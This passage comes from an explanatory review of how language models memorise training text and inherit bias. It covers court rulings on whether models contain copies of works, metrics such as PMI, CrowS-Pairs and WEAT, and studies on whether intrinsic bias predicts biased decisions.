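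The measured rate also depends on the prompt. With 800 tokens of context instead of 50, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from 12.5 to nearly 80 per cent. Fine-tuning can also raise the rate. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models reproduced between 2.5 and more than 15 times as much of the test books as an ordinary version of GPT-4o did.

Developers sometimes conclude too much from a low rate. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which presents a 41-billion-token collection of Portuguese web text, calls memorisation "minimal" because more than 99 per cent of sampled documents yielded six or fewer matching words in a row. That is good evidence that the model rarely recites its training text when given half a document, but it doesn't show what the model has stored or what happened with the remaining documents. The TildeOpen developers also found a low average, but they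 checked the extremes and found individual documents that their model continued almost word for word.

However, a low rate is a lower bound on memorisation only if the matches reflect memorisation. A rate based on 10-token matches, like the 7.54 per cent for Wikipedia, can be too high.

### Two courts, two answers

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart on whether a model contains the works it trained on. In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs on request. The court ruled for GEMA in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025). According to the headnotes, a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt, and a memorised work counts as a copy because it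 is physically fixed in the model and people can make it perceptible again, even if only indirectly. As Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the legal exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of training data but not the training itself.

According to the accounting firm PwC, the court considered the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance. This is an informal version of the comparison with unseen text. An expert could have made the comparison explicit by measuring how often the same prompts produced lyrics written after the model's training.

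In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claims about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith (2025), rejected this argument. She wrote that after training "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that the weights are purely the product of learned patterns and features (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

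The two courts had very different evidence. The Munich judges had lyrics that the model had reproduced, whereas Getty acknowledged that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store its images, as the legal directory Chambers notes. The London court therefore did not have to weigh measurements of memorisation like those for *Harry Potter*. The courts also disagreed on the principle of whether "patterns" in the weights can amount to a copy when they are specific enough to regenerate the work.

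The Munich court took the same view on 31 July 2026, when it ruled against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works in an altered and incomplete form. None of the three rulings is settled. *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the German music site laut.de, described the Suno judgment as not yet final and the OpenAI judgment as under appeal. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

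Even if the Munich approach survives, it does not settle how to treat memorised text that is very hard to extract. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised about 56 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* in a form that it would not reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2025 that such text might still matter to copyright law as a copy inside the model. A court that requires the work to be perceptible, even indirectly, would have to decide how many attempts it can take to extract the text before it no longer counts as perceptible.

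## How much of a model's bias comes from its training data?

A model can memorise particular documents, but it can also learn a bias from patterns spread across millions of them. In the hiring example, model A's gap of 0.24 between the two groups' shortlisting rates might come from the firm's old decisions, the base model's pretraining text or the training process. To separate these sources, an auditor needs to measure bias in both the text and the model, and run an experiment that connects the two.

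### Measuring bias in a text collection

The simplest measure is how often each group appears in the training data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues searched Dolma, the text collection used to train the open model OLMo 7B, for sentences that contained both an occupation and a gendered word such as "she" or "him". Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8 per cent. Women were also underrepresented relative to US employment figures.

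Keyword counts include irrelevant uses, such as "blind date" in a count of references to blind people. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, trained one classifier to discard such cases and another to label the tone towards the group as positive, neutral or negative. They ran both on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among racial groups, white people had by far the highest share of negative sentences, at over 20 per cent. This is probably because writers seldom mention that someone is white unless race is part of the story. The words most associated with negative mentions of white people included "supremacist" and "racists". A high negative share is therefore hard to interpret without reading some of the sentences.

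A third approach measures which words occur together. Common words co-occur often by chance, so researchers use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the actual rate with the rate expected if the words were independent:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

Suppose that "nurse" appears in 20 of 1,000 sentences, "she" in 100 and "he" in 200. "Nurse" appears with "she" in 8 sentences and with "he" in 4.

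PMI(nurse, she) = log₂ [0.008 / (0.02 × 0.1)] = log₂ 4 = 2

PMI(nurse, he) = log₂ [0.004 / (0.02 × 0.2)] = log₂ 1 = 0

"Nurse" appears with "she" four times as often as chance would predict, and with "he" at exactly the chance rate. The raw counts, 8 and 4, understate the difference because "he" is more common overall.

PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a surname appeared only once, in a sentence with "nurse", its PMI with "nurse" would be log₂ 50, or about 5.6, based on that one sentence. PMI also doesn't account for meaning, so "not every white person is racist" strengthens the association between "white" and "racist" as much as an accusation would.

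These measures are fairly easy to change by editing the text. Udagawa and colleagues removed negative sentences until they made up at most 1 per cent of the total for each group, which cut the probability of finding "terrorist" in a sentence about Arabs to 46 per cent of its earlier value. But they did not train a model on the edited text, so nobody knows how much less biased such a model would be.

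### Scoring a model with paired sentences

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two widely used tests, measure whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotypes than to their opposites. CrowS-Pairs, for example, compares "Old people can't learn new tricks" with the same sentence about young people. StereoSet compares different endings to a sentence, such as ones that describe a chess player as Asian or Hispanic. It also includes a nonsensical ending ("fox") to check that the model can tell which endings make sense.

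The analyst divides the log-probability of each sentence by the sentence's length in bytes, so that longer sentences are not penalised. The bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher result. The size of each preference doesn't affect the score, so a model that very slightly favoured the stereotype in every pair would score 100 per cent.

It is doubtful that a score of 50 per cent on CrowS-Pairs means a model is unbiased, though people usually treat it that way. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 2 1B scored 46 per cent before any training, and only 21 per cent on the pairs about religion. A network with random weights has learned nothing about religion, so these scores must come from accidents of wording and length. Pretraining roughly doubled the religion score to 43 per cent, yet the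 model still seems to lean against religious stereotypes when measured from 50.

Question-and-answer tests have a different problem with small or early models. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test, the two smaller OLMo 2 models chose certain answer letters much more often than others. The stereotyped answers were spread evenly over the letters, so a model that always chose "B" would appear almost unbiased.

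### Following bias through training

Yahia and colleagues ran the paired-sentence tests on more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. The table gives CrowS-Pairs scores for OLMo 2 1B.

| Point in training | Overall, % | Race, % | Religion, % | Disability, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1 | 52.6 | 20.7 | 52.3 |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9 | 55.5 | 34.2 | 73.8 |
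| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1 | 58.5 | 43.2 | 75.4 |
| End of pretraining | 59.7 | 59.4 | 43.2 | 75.4 |
| After all later training | 59.7 | 56.3 | 44.1 | 70.8 |

Nearly 90 per cent of the rise in the overall score during pretraining happened in the first 6.8 per cent of pretraining, and about two thirds happened in the first 0.5 per cent. Later training, which included fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences, changed the scores in some categories by a few points but did not change the overall score.

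The timing alone is weak evidence of the cause, because most of a model's language skills also improve early. Yahia and colleagues therefore checked whether the model's preferences matched its training text. For a pair that describes Italians as lazy or diligent, they calculated PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent), counting words within 40 words of each other as co-occurring. They then correlated this difference with the model's preferences across all the pairs, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no positive correlation before training, but one had appeared on both tests by step 2,000 of about 1.9 million, and it largely persisted through later training. The same pattern appeared in Pythia 1B, which was trained on different text.

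This is good evidence that the model's stereotypes follow the text, but it does not prove that the co-occurrences caused them. Some of the stereotyped sentences may just be more natural English, so their words would co-occur more often and the model would assign them higher probability anyway. Ruling this out would require retraining the model without the co-occurrences.

Activation patching between base models and their fine-tuned versions gave further evidence that bias persists through fine-tuning. Activations from either version restored the stereotyped preference in the other about as well as the other's own activations did. However, these tests measure the probabilities that models assign to pre-written sentences. A chat model could keep the same probabilities and still learn to avoid stereotypes in its answers.

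### Different seeds and different data

Two models can differ in bias even if they were trained on the same text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seeds, which also set the order of the data. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores spanned 3.94 percentage points, but their scores for physical appearance spanned 19.44. The researchers conclude that an overall score can hide large differences in particular kinds of bias.

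Much of the contrast comes from the number of test pairs. Only 72 of the 1,677 pairs concern physical appearance, so 19.44 points is 14 pairs. If each of those 72 preferences were an independent coin toss weighted 57 to 43, the average result, the standard deviation between runs would be 5.8 points, close to the actual 5.9. The number of pairs may not explain everything, since the disability score varied by only 12.3 points with 65 pairs. Still, an auditor could not attribute a ten-point difference between two models' physical appearance scores to their training data.

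To study the data itself, Yahia and colleagues tested 25 models with 1 billion parameters each from DataDecide, a project that trained models of the same design on different data recipes. One set of recipes mixed two text collections, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, in different proportions.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline, % | CrowS-Pairs, % | StereoSet, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| 25 | 57.7 | 61.8 |
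| 50 | 58.6 | 61.4 |
| 75 | 58.6 | 63.5 |
| 100 | 59.2 | 61.9 |

On StereoSet, the score went up, down, up and down again as the share increased, and the 75 per cent mixture scored higher than either collection alone. On CrowS-Pairs, the score rose steadily. The StereoSet pattern could easily be noise, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals extend about two points either way and all overlap. Each recipe also had only one seed.

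Some changes to the recipe had larger effects. When the developers kept only the 3 per cent of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier for educational text ranked highest, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2 to 52.0. This 7.2-point drop is larger than the whole range across the ten Pythia seeds, although those models were smaller. Filtering does not always reduce measured bias, though. A different quality filter lowered the score by 1.9 points on DCLM-Baseline but raised it by 3.7 on another collection.

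*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 131 CLIP models, which match images with captions. The choice of training dataset predicted bias in the models' representations better than their size or design did, and datasets filtered for better performance tended to go with more bias. The study compared existing models, whose developers may have changed other things along with the dataset, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the DataDecide comparison, in which only the data changed.

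### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested how much of a model's bias comes from the base model and how much from the fine-tuning data. They studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". To score a bias, they asked each question in a neutral form and in a form designed to trigger the bias, then scaled the difference in the answers to between −1 and 1.

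Cross-tuning trains each of two base models on each of two sets of instruction data, which gives four combinations. The study used OLMo 7B and T5 11B, an older Google model, with the instruction data originally used for each, and repeated every combination with three seeds. Each resulting model had a profile of 32 bias scores. If the biases came mainly from the instruction data, models that shared this data should have similar profiles, whereas if they came mainly from the base model, models that shared a base should be more alike.

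The base model mattered more than the instruction data. The average distance between profiles was 1.18 for models with the same base and 1.33 for models with different bases. It was 1.24 for models with the same instruction data and 1.28 for models with different instruction data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The swap is good evidence that the base model affects them, because the same instruction data produced different profiles on different bases. But the distances, 1.33 and 1.18, differ only modestly. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, size and pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show which difference was responsible. The fine-tuning was fairly light. It trained a small set of extra weights and, for one of the instruction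 sets, used only 350,000 of the 15 million examples. Heavier fine-tuning might have changed the profiles more.

Some of these biases were also weak before fine-tuning. On a test of whether believable conclusions distort logical judgement, OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 with its original fine-tuning, and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to a latent bias that pretraining creates and fine-tuning brings out. It would be just as accurate to say that these biases needed both stages.

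### Biases that appear after pretraining

Political preferences seem to depend more on later training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven models on invented disputes between countries, such as one in which a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace. Each model had to choose which country acted more justifiably, and the results were averaged over both orders of the answers.

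The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B was close to neutral towards China, while the chat version favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1. After pretraining, the three Western models shifted against China and three of the four Chinese models shifted in its favour, though only Qwen ended up clearly favourable.

These results are compatible with those of Yahia and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Word associations are everywhere in pretraining text, whereas developers later shape whether a model takes sides when asked. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that a base model might have preferences that their multiple-choice test does not detect. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) describes a similar case, in which base models almost never changed their answers in response to misleading cues in the prompt,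 but their activations already contained a weak form of the direction that drove this behaviour in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning made it three to five times stronger.

Comparing a base model with its chat version can show when a behaviour appeared, but it can't rule out that pretraining contributed to it. Pretraining and fine-tuning are also not fully separate. For example, earlier fine-tuned Qwen models generated part of Qwen 2.5's pretraining data.

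### Inheritance and amplification

A model inherits a bias if it reproduces one in its training data. Bias amplification occurs when the model's bias is stronger than the one in the data:

amplification = bias in the model's output − bias in the training data

A negative result means the model weakened the bias. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out that a model with a result of zero can still be biased, because zero only means that it is no more biased than its data.

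The formula can mislead if the direction of the bias varies. Suppose women are 80 per cent of the nurses in the training text and 90 per cent in the model's output, while their share of engineers falls from 20 to 10 per cent. Both stereotypes have grown by 10 points, but the average change in women's share is zero. The measure proposed in *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) reverses the sign where the original association is negative, which gives the correct average of 10 points. A measure from 2017 counts only groups with more than an even share of the training data, so it would show no amplification if the data were split 50–50 and the model's output 70–30. *DPA* (Tokas, 2024) proposes a measure that handles both balanced data and changes of direction.

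Thaler and colleagues used the average change in women's share to compare OLMo 7B's output with its training data, Dolma. The base model's output closely followed the training text, but with slightly fewer women. The average is a reasonable guide here because women were already the minority in most occupations. Fine-tuned versions mentioned women more often but kept the stereotypical pattern of who does which job.

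Even when a model's output closely matches its training data, developers cannot infer from that match how to change the data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, ask what share of women the training data should contain for an image generator to depict women in each profession at the rate in official US statistics. They report that no studies connect the share in the data to the rate in the output across the whole of training.

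### The ClinicalBERT audit

In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) argues that the medical model's biases mostly did not come from its training data. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT, an early Google language model, trained further on notes from a US hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" before "patient", and measured the probability that the model gave to words such as "refused" and "agitated". Soetan always compared these probabilities with those for a white male patient.

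Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 (65.6 per cent) were in the opposite direction to those in the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as frequent in Black patients' notes as in white patients' notes (15.4 against 7.8 per 10,000 words), but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. For Black patients, 12 of 15 differences were in the opposite direction. Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself, and calls this amplification.

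By the usual definition, an association that changes direction is a reversal, not an amplification. If the model's associations were unrelated to the notes, about half would contradict them, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 about 11 per cent of the time. The audit is therefore only weak evidence that the model systematically reverses its data, though it is evidence against simple copying.

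Some of the contradictions depend on tiny differences. "Agitated" appeared 4.62 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 4.38 times for white patients. The published rates for Black patients are all multiples of about 0.77, the rate that one occurrence in 13,000 words would give. If the sample was that size, "agitated" appeared six times, and one fewer would have turned two contradictions into agreements.

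The comparison also uses information that may not have been in the model's training text. Soetan grouped the notes by the race recorded in the hospital's database, but ClinicalBERT trained on the text of the notes. If a note did not mention the patient's race, the model had little opportunity to associate the note's words with that race. Soetan acknowledges that explicit descriptions like those in the test sentences may be rare in the notes.

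Even a well-measured contradiction would not show that the model created the association, because ClinicalBERT could have inherited it from BERT, which had already trained on general text before any training on hospital notes. An auditor could test this by running the same sentences through the original BERT. If the association was already present, the hospital notes did not introduce it.

### Finding the source of model A's gap

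An auditor with the vendor's cooperation could use cross-tuning on model A. She would fine-tune two base models on the firm's old decisions and on decisions by the panel that saw no names or addresses, then measure the gap in shortlisting rates for each combination. These are invented results:

| | Firm's old decisions | Panel's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's base | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Another base | 0.22 | 0.02 |

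Here the old decisions add 0.20 to the gap whichever base she uses, and model A's base adds 0.02 whichever decisions she uses. She could reasonably report that most of the gap came from the firm's records if the results held up across several seeds.

It might not make sense to attribute a percentage of the gap to pretraining and the rest to fine-tuning. If the gap were 0.24 in the top left cell and zero in the other three, it would depend on the combination of that base model and those fine-tuning records, and removing either would eliminate all of it.

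The experiment also treats each base model as a unit, so if model A's base did contribute to the bias, the auditor would not know whether its pretraining text, its design or its random seed was responsible. Separating these would require pretraining new models, which is why most controlled evidence on pretraining data comes from models with about a billion parameters.

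## Does bias measured inside a model predict biased decisions?

Researchers distinguish intrinsic bias from extrinsic bias. Intrinsic bias is bias in a model's representations or word preferences, measured apart from any application. CrowS-Pairs is one test for it. Extrinsic bias is bias in the decisions or text a model produces in an application, such as model A's gap in shortlisting rates. An analyst can run an intrinsic test before anyone has decided what the model is for, but the score helps someone choose a hiring model only if models with worse scores also tend to make more biased decisions.

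### The Word Embedding Association Test

Many intrinsic metrics derive from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016; final version in *Science*, 2017). The test applies to word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts such as "flower" and "pleasant".

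WEAT uses two lists of target words, such as two sets of occupations, and two lists of attribute words, such as male and female words. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

For each target word *w*, the analyst calculates

*s*(*w*) = average cosine with the first attribute list − average cosine with the second

The effect size compares the two target lists, *X* and *Y*:

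*d* = (average *s* over *X* − average *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the target words

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, "he" was (1, 0) and "she" was (0, 1).

| Target word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mechanic | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| engineer | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| librarian | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
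| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The average is 0.44 for the first two words and −0.44 for the last two, and the standard deviation is 0.50, so *d* = 0.88 / 0.50 = 1.76, out of a maximum of 2. To see whether chance could explain the result, the analyst tries every other way of dividing the target words into two equal lists. Real tests use longer lists, but the four words here allow six divisions, and only the real one gives a difference this large, so the *p*-value is 1/6.

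The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, but not how large the differences are. If every value of *s* in the table were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.76.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Pleasant words were closer to flowers than to insects (*d* = 1.50) and closer to European American names than to African American names (1.41). Career words, relative to family words, were closer to male names than to female names (1.81). A related score for 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who were women.

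They also used the names from an experiment in which economists sent employers nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview than equally qualified applicants with African American names. In the embedding, the European American names were again closer to pleasant words (*d* = 1.50). But no software made a hiring decision in this comparison, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues assumed that closeness to pleasant words corresponded to an interview invitation.

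### Hundreds of models and no reliable correlation

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested on a large scale whether bias measured inside a model predicts bias in applications. They point out that WEAT was first used to detect human-like associations in text, and that researchers later used it to predict bias in applications without checking whether it could.

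The researchers trained word embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText. They made the embeddings more or less stereotyped, either by removing some of the stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by moving the word vectors after training. For each embedding, they measured WEAT, built an application that used the embedding and measured the application's bias. One application worked out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference), and the others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. If WEAT were a good predictor of application bias, the two measurements should have risen and fallen together.

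WEAT, which measures bias in word embeddings, seldom predicted bias in the application. For coreference, the two had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but none with fastText. For English hate speech, one measure of application bias rose with WEAT when the researchers had altered the word vectors directly and fell with it when they had edited the training text, so the two patterns cancelled out. Spanish hate speech showed no consistent positive correlation. With unmodified embeddings, the English hate-speech detector was 10 percentage points more precise on tweets about men than on tweets about women when it used fastText, but 4 points less precise when it used word2vec. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers to test the application directly.

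### Measuring the same stereotype twice

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) object that the two measurements often concerned different stereotypes. One WEAT word list tests whether an embedding associates men with mathematics and women with the arts, while the coreference test, WinoBias, checks whether a system assumes that physicians are men and secretaries are women. An embedding could easily have one of these biases without the other.

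They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings for each comparison and took the WEAT words from the application's test data. The table gives the range of correlations across the two algorithms and several measures of application bias.

| Application | Words from the application's test | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
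| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, matching the words in the two tests turned almost no correlation into a strong one. However, Katô and Miyao also changed which words they made more or less stereotyped. In the matched condition, they directly moved words like "physician" and "he", which both tests then measured. The strong correlation is good evidence that associations between particular words can affect an application that relies on them, but the set-up was unusually favourable.

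Matching did not help much with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the detector's decision depends on more than the associations of single words. They also warn against treating a WEAT score of zero as evidence that there is no bias. The performance of coreference systems built on embeddings with that score still differed by about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

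The choice of test data matters for newer models too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic metric that had correlated strongly with application bias when both were measured on the same dataset. The metric explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in application bias when it was measured on WinoBias instead. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five language models on a set of biographies and found that a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with their bias on that task, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less. Competent analysts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models by choosing different intrinsic tests.

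### Chilean surnames and hiring scores

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) tested the link on eight current chat models, giving each 1,032 prompts. In Santiago, some surnames are much more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so a model could learn to associate them with high status. The prompts used ten of these elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames tested whether models were responding to status or just to unusual names.

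Abdullah X measured association by giving each model only a surname and having it divide 100 probability points among levels of university prestige, and among types of secondary school. He measured decisions by writing 192 invented profiles for university admission, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. The models scored each profile with no name, with an elite surname and with a common one. Only the name changed, so any consistent difference in score must come from it.

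| Model | Association, elite minus common (points) | Decision effect (score points) | Decision effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 | −0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 |
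| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 |

Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, and all eight gave them more than rare ones. The effects on decisions were mostly tiny. A small study can miss a real effect, so Abdullah X also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a preset limit. Gemini, Claude, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek passed with a limit of 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to pass. Llama had a small preference for elite surnames (*p* = 0.040) and narrowly failed.

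Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was *r* = 0.201 (*p* = 0.633). The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for eight models runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which is too wide to settle whether the two are related. The result also depends on the units, because the models used the scoring scale very differently. If the decision effects are in standard deviations, as in the table's last column, the correlation is about −0.19. In a finer comparison of 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was close to zero (*r* = 0.065, *p* = 0.565).

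The individual models are better evidence than the correlation. Gemini associated elite surnames with high status more strongly than any other model, yet those surnames had practically no effect on its decisions. Inferring discrimination in these decisions from its association score would therefore have been a mistake.

The finding may not extend to decisions based on less clear evidence. Each profile contained four clear kinds of relevant evidence, which left little room for a surname to affect the decision. When Abdullah X removed the explicit weights for the evidence, no difference between elite and common surnames remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But he skipped the planned checks with repeated runs and English prompts because the project had spent $7.10, above the $6.75 limit he had set for starting them. The study also measured association from the models'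 answers, not from their activations. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) cites earlier evidence that association tests of this kind predict biased behaviour better than tests on embeddings do, but Abdullah X's results suggest that even these tests can fail to predict biased decisions.

### The same pattern, but less bias

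Some recent studies have found much stronger links. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier researchers often missed the transfer of bias because they used one metric for the original model and another for the application. They used the same metric for both. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model took a male pronoun than a female pronoun to refer to the person in that occupation. They measured this first by having the model continue a sentence, then by asking it a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples.

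The correlation between the two sets of occupation scores was at least 0.94 in all four models. For other kinds of bias, measured with BBQ questions, the correlation ranged from at least 0.42 for nationality to at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status. These correlations are strong evidence that a model's stereotypes can persist when a developer adapts it by prompting, without changing its weights.

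But the amount of bias can change even when the correlation is high. If a prompt reduced every occupation's score to a tenth, the correlation would be 1 even though 90 per cent of the bias had gone. Something similar happened with Llama 3 70B, whose average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points under the multiple-choice prompt.

The correlation is also across occupations within one model, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared different embeddings. An auditor who knows that a model associates carpentry with men can use a correlation across occupations to guess where its decisions will be biased. To choose between two models, she needs to know whether the one with the worse intrinsic score will make more biased decisions, and that requires a correlation across models.

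The task also matters. With the multiple-choice prompt, Llama 3 8B's average bias was 48.7 points on sentences where the pronoun could refer to either person, but 7.3 points on sentences with one correct reading. A model may rely on stereotypes mainly when it has little other information, which could explain why the detailed profiles in the surname study produced such small effects.

Sivakumar and colleagues also tried prompts designed to reduce bias, and none worked consistently across models. Telling Llama 3 8B the opposite of common stereotypes, for example that all flutists are men, reversed the pattern, giving a correlation of −0.62, but with Falcon 40B the correlation stayed at 0.87. An auditor should therefore test a model with the prompt the firm will use.

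### Removing stereotypes before the decision

A correlation cannot establish that intrinsic bias causes biased decisions. A more direct test is to reduce the intrinsic bias and see whether the decisions become fairer. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They trained three models to give similar probabilities to the answers "women" and "men" for questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?"

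They then used the original and altered models to predict people's income, employment and credit risk. In one set-up, a simple classifier made the prediction from the model's activations. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned the model to make the prediction itself. They measured differences between men and women in accuracy, positive predictions and error rates on three datasets in both set-ups, which gives 18 comparisons per model.

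| Model | Stereotype gap before | Stereotype gap after | Fairness measures improved, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 | 0.059 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 | 0.092 | 14 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 | 0.029 | 18 |

Fairness improved in 47 of the 54 comparisons, with no significant loss of accuracy. The comparisons overlap, so they are not independent, but they are good evidence that reducing stereotypes about money can make financial predictions somewhat fairer.

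The size of the improvement was much harder to predict. Llama's stereotype gap fell by about 90 per cent, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict income, the gap in positive predictions between men and women barely moved, from 0.308 to 0.303. On the small credit dataset, the same gap rose from 0.050 to 0.118. A developer who reported only the 90 per cent fall would greatly overstate how much fairer the decisions had become.

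### When further training makes models alike

Differences in intrinsic bias between models may also shrink during adaptation. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They built systems that caption images and answer questions about them by connecting each CLIP model to the same language model and training only the connecting layers, on the same data.

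They calculated 28 correlations between bias in the original CLIP models and bias in the finished systems. None was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (*p* = 0.06). With ten models, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a moderate link, but the results also showed no consistent pattern. A likely reason is that the systems had become more alike. The average similarity between the models' representations rose from 0.940 before the training to 0.994 afterwards.

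Ghate and colleagues, by contrast, found that CLIP's biases do carry over when people use the model without further training. The two results are compatible because further training can override differences between the original models. This probably explains some of the disagreement over language models too, since Sivakumar and colleagues did not change the weights and many of the earlier negative results came from fine-tuned models.

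The intrinsic bias scores also depended on which pictures Ramos and colleagues used. One CLIP model had the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole image collection but the highest on pictures containing guitars.

### Biased activations behind equal outputs

Activations can differ between groups even when a model's decisions do not. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) identified directions in several open models' activations that represent the user's competence. A user's gender, race or socioeconomic status shifted the activations along these directions, even where the usual tests of behaviour found no disparity. Pushing the activations along the same directions changed the models' behaviour in a hiring task, so the representation can affect decisions. This does not establish whether it affects them in ordinary use, because a researcher can push activations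 further than a real application would.

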